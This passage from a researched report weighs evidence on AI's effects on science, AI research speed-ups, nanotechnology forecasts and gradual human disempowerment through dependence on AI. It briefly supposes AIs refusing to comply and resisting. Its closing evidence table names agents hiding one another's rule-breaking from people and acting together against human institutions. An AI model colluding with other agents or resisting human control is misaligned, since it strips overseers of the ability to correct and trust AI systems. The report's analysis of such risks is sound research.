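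The dispute shows that a government can seriously harm an AI company, and that courts can restrain the government. But strong government powers don't necessarily lead to tighter limits on AI. The Pentagon used its powers against a company that wanted to restrict how the military used its AI. Supporters of each side could say they were defending human control, whether elected officials' control over a supplier or people's control over weapons and surveillance.

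In both cases, the companies had human managers who obeyed the authorities or took them to court. Neither case shows what would happen if AIs refused to comply and had the means to resist.

### How dependence could weaken those powers

A power to switch something off is only useful if people can manage without it. California's order inconvenienced some passengers. If driverless lorries delivered most of the state's food and the haulage companies no longer employed drivers, a similar order could empty the shops within days. The agency would have the same legal authority but would be much more reluctant to use it.

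*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this could happen throughout society without any conspiracy among AIs. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to take part. Governments need workers to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders, so they have some reason to keep both reasonably content. If machines did the work and the fighting, that reason would weaken. Making each AI do what its developer intended would not solve the problem, because developers and their customers would still have an incentive to replace people.

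Relying on AI could also erode people's ability to judge what it is doing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which officials hand more decisions to AI because they come to see human debate as slow and expensive. Their staff get less practice and become worse at questioning the results, which makes it seem sensible to hand over still more. An inspector who has spent ten years approving an AI's safety reports may no longer be able to write one. Voters and ministers could end up with little influence even if they keep all their formal rights.

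Competition would make gradual dependence on AI harder to stop. Genewein and colleagues note that countries which adopt powerful technologies tend to gain influence over those that resist, whether or not the technologies improve people's lives. A government might see the danger and still adopt AI to keep its army or its companies from falling behind. However, they also say that accidents and public anger could lead to strict limits on AI, especially if the harm was easy to see. Gradual dependence would cause fewer such shocks than obvious failures, such as a self-driving car ignoring the police.

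*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A long pause, whatever its cause, would give institutions time to notice what they had lost and rebuild some of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore it. For example, a hospital would have a real choice about whether to keep using AI if it could still run its wards without it for a month, but not if it had dismissed everyone who knew how.

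## What evidence would confirm or undercut the projections?

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have been too cautious, while forecasts of nanotechnology were far too optimistic. A prediction that AI will soon produce nanotechnology, or transform some other laboratory science, depends on both kinds of forecast.

### Two records of forecasting

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. The table puts some of these forecasts beside older ones about nanotechnology.

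| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd, 2025: AI will score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: AI will score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic will together have yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
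| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI will solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Drexler, mid-1990s: molecular nanotechnology will arrive around 2015 | Not yet |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: it will arrive by 2010 | Not yet |
| Nanofactory Collaboration: many tips will assemble complex structures by 2023, and nanofactories will be on sale by 2030 | By 2026, single-layer carbon patterns on silicon |

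Todd expected more of AI than most people did but still underestimated how fast it would progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts assumed that it would partly return to the older trend.

The AI forecasters who did well could extend measured trends in computing power, spending and test scores, all of which had been rising for years. Nobody could do this for nanotechnology in the 1990s, because no laboratory had taken even the first step in building with carbon the way Drexler proposed. He had calculated what a finished factory could do, but those calculations couldn't be used to estimate how long it would take to learn to keep a microscope tip in good repair.

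Skill at forecasting one subject may not transfer to another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about 2026. The technical ones mostly came true, including progress from chatbots to agents. But Kokotajlo also expected the internet to split along ideological lines, which did not happen. Similarly, Todd and most other forecasters underestimated how capable AI would be by now, but correctly expected that it would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

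The Nanofactory Collaboration had little money and no AI that could do days of skilled work, so we can't infer from its failure how a well-funded nanotechnology project with such AI would do. Its failure is a better reason to distrust any projected date that nobody has worked out from the experiments required.

### How fast is AI research going?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates AI's effect on research by comparing Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on staffing, AI use, computing power and test scores, including the scores of unreleased models. The cleanest test would be to let only half of a company's researchers use AI, but few researchers would now agree to work without it.

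Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

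Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Public data are a poor substitute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

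Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster AI researchers must be working. AI improves through more computing power for training and through better algorithms. Computing power for training was not growing faster than before, so algorithms had to account for all of the acceleration. If algorithms normally contribute half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power stays fixed, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates very roughly a tenfold increase, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

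Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less of the credit. A company whose researchers worked much faster would have good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the power it uses to train its final models. Tadepalli uses this formula:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments. Increasing labour alone tenfold makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, but increasing both tenfold makes it ten times as fast. When Tadepalli allows for the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

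Even so, the result counts against the view that AI labour is useless without more equipment. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks it rules out the strongest versions of that view, though a shortage of computing power could still slow AI research later.

A speed-up in AI research may not carry over to laboratory science. An AI researcher's experiments are programs that can run at any hour and often return a score automatically, and a company can run more of them by buying more chips. A biologist can buy more mice but can't make them grow faster. If labour's exponent in some laboratory science were 0.2 instead of 0.55, ten times the labour would make that science only 1.6 times as fast. METR also measured progress only on well-specified tasks, and much of the work in medicine is finding out what to measure. Testing whether biology has sped up would require tracking results in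 biology, such as the time from choosing a drug's target to showing that the drug helps patients.

### Do AI users publish more while science narrows?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers and tended to cluster in areas with plenty of data. The study measured this range by representing each paper as a point, with similar papers close together, and comparing how far samples of papers spread out.

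The scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive or better funded, so the threefold difference cannot all be attributed to AI. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison cannot remove every difference between those who adopted AI and those who didn't.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues reported in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) that scientists who began drafting papers with language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Contaldi (2026) describes a dispute over the method. The researchers dated each scientist's use of AI from the first month a detector flagged one of their abstracts. Someone who submits five papers in a month gives the detector five chances to flag one, so the method tends to select unusually busy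 months. Critics found that the method produced an apparent gain even when they assigned the dates artificially. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the original finding.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found little sign that the range of topics in science as a whole was narrowing. They used 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to measure how much the vocabulary of randomly chosen papers overlapped each year. The variety of topics stayed level in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before the language models of late 2022. An apparent drop in the health and life sciences mostly disappeared once they filtered out standard phrases, such as those about licences and authors' roles.

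These findings are compatible. Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, and only 0.75% of the papers in their data used it. A group that small can be narrower than the rest with almost no effect on the total. AI-based research may also vary a good deal. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to greater novelty, but finds that this depends heavily on how researchers use it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a theory in which moderately capable AI draws scientists towards familiar questions, because it makes those easier to answer, and only highly capable AI draws them towards new ones. If that is right, studies of older tools may be a poor guide to the effect of better ones.

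Most of this evidence predates AI agents that can work for long periods without help. Contaldi looked for the effect of these agents on the number of papers submitted to arXiv, a website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post new work. Growth in submissions rose sharply between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after several companies released such agents. Contaldi had an AI agent do the analysis and write the first draft. The table compares submissions from January to September with those from the same months a year earlier, leaving out papers also listed under computer science.

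| Field | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6% | 44% |
| Theoretical particle physics | 4% | 22% |
| Astrophysics | 12% | 14% |
| Experimental particle physics | 14% | 11% |
| Quantitative biology | 20% | −3% |

In the only survey Contaldi could find, mathematicians used a popular coding agent less than researchers in other fields, yet their output rose most. The increase was largest in fields where research is mainly reasoning and writing. This fits the argument that AI relieves a shortage of thinking but not a shortage of experiments. The evidence covers only papers, though, and the number of discoveries may have changed much less.

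### The materials study that MIT disavowed

In late 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which for a few months seemed to be excellent evidence that AI speeds up laboratory research. The paper described more than 1,000 scientists at an unnamed American company, which had supposedly randomized when each team received an AI tool for designing materials. Scientists with the tool appeared to discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. Random assignment would have addressed the concern that AI users were simply better scientists, and prominent economists praised the work.

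In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew the materials field asked how the tool worked and why he had never heard of a laboratory with such gains. MIT investigated, and in May it announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper now deserves no weight as evidence for or against AI's ability to help materials scientists.

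### Why counts are weak evidence

Even with genuine data, the study would mostly have counted materials and patents, which vary enormously in value. In 2023 Google DeepMind published AI predictions of about 380,000 stable crystals. Someone still had to make each crystal, confirm its identity and find a use for it. The dispute over the A-Lab's 43 products showed that chemists can disagree for years about what a synthesis has produced.

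Paper counts are also a flawed measure because AI makes papers easier to write, so more papers need not mean more knowledge. Writing quality is no longer much help in judging papers either. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers written with AI, complex language had become a sign of weaker work. Contaldi reports that from October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. Future counts will therefore partly reflect the limit.

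A more informative measure would be the number of results that have passed a test outside the group that produced them, such as drugs that work in trials or materials that a second laboratory has made and measured.

### Estimating one technology at a time

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed a way to study the step from capable AI to new technology:

1. Choose one technology and define it exactly.
2. Fix some assumptions about the AI, such as its abilities, its speed, the number of copies and the machines it can control.
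3. Work out how much time, or what other resources, such an AI would need to build it.

Epoch AI disputes the objection that people have already done this. It says most existing work forecasts total economic output, which could rise a hundredfold without showing whether AIs could build a particular weapon. Comparisons with fast-breeding fruit flies show only that some physical things can double quickly. Exploratory engineering is much closer, but it usually leaves AI out, and Epoch AI could think of only one public example that includes it, Binder's design for solar power.

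Another objection is that the future is too uncertain to forecast. Epoch AI responds with examples of forecasts that succeeded. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples to make its point, and says it aims more to find a plausible route than to predict a date. But its third step is to estimate how long the work would take, which the nanotechnologists got wrong.

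Epoch AI suggests, as a reply to critics who say that nobody can model a superintelligence, first estimating what a billion AIs could do if each were only as good as the best human experts. If these AIs could develop nanotechnology within a few years, smarter AIs could too. Otherwise, the estimate would at least show what smarter AIs would have to do better.

CBN's method of placing carbon pairs is a good test case. The goal could be to place a million pairs in a planned pattern with a 50% chance of making no mistakes, which requires a failure rate of about 7 in 10 million. CBN's failure rate is now about 7 in 100, so it would have to fall by a factor of 100,000. Even if AIs thought instantly and ran 100 instruments day and night, with each making one attempt a minute, each improved design would still need new molecules and parts, which take time to make and test.

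| Effect of each new design | Designs needed | If each takes three months | If each takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the failure rate | 17 | About 4 years | 17 years |
| Cuts the failure rate to a tenth | 5 | 15 months | 5 years |

Confirming the final failure rate would take about another month. These numbers are only illustrative. A reliable way to repair mistakes would make the goal easier to reach, while an unforeseen problem could stop the failure rate from falling at all. Even success would leave CBN very far from a factory. All four cases assume that thinking takes no time, yet their estimates range from 15 months to 17 years. Narrowing that range would require knowing how long CBN takes to make and test a new molecule, and how much each new molecule improves the results.

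### What to watch for

Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how far AI has automated AI research, because this takes modest effort and could greatly improve forecasts. Similar tracking of laboratories, factories and groups of agents could do the same.

An observation should raise confidence in a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. A result that is 80% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false should raise the reader's confidence to 80%. If those likelihoods are 90% and 80%, confidence should rise only to about 53%. Another famous mathematical proof by an AI would be very weak evidence for claims about laboratory science, because people who doubt those claims now expect more proofs too.

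| Observable result | Claim it bears on | How it should move a reasonable reader |
|---|---|---|
| AI proves more famous theorems | AI will greatly speed up laboratory science | Hardly at all |
| The number of papers in a field doubles | AI will greatly speed up that field | Slightly towards it, at most |
| Experimental fields speed up as much as theoretical ones, judged by results that other laboratories confirm | AI will greatly speed up laboratory science | Strongly towards it |
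| Drugs with AI-chosen targets pass phase 2 trials twice as often as usual | AI will compress decades of progress in medicine | Towards it |
| Years after AI matches the best biologists, drugs still fail as often and take as long to develop | AI will compress decades of progress in medicine | Strongly away from it |
| AI research slows sharply when computing power for experiments stops growing | Plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce equipment | Away from it |
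| An automated laboratory runs for a year without human repairs, and outside chemists confirm its products | Machines can take over physical research | Strongly towards it |
| Failure rates in placing carbon fall tenfold every few months | Molecular nanotechnology could arrive within years | Towards it |
| Failure rates barely change after years of work on AI-run instruments | Molecular nanotechnology could arrive within years | Away from it |
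| Output of robots and machine tools doubles every year for several years | Automated industry can grow explosively | Strongly towards it |
| Thousands of agents run a large project for a year without human coordinators, and beat a small team with the same computing power | Organisations of AIs can outperform human ones | Strongly towards it |
| Large teams keep stalling or drifting apart even as individual models improve | Organisations of AIs can outperform human ones | Away from it |
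| Agents with different owners hide one another's rule-breaking from people | AIs would act together against human institutions | Towards it |
| Agents report one another even when they have no reason to think anyone is watching | AIs would act together against human institutions | Away from it |
| A government shuts down a widely used AI system, and essential services carry on | Dependence on AI will leave people unable to control it | Away from it, for now |
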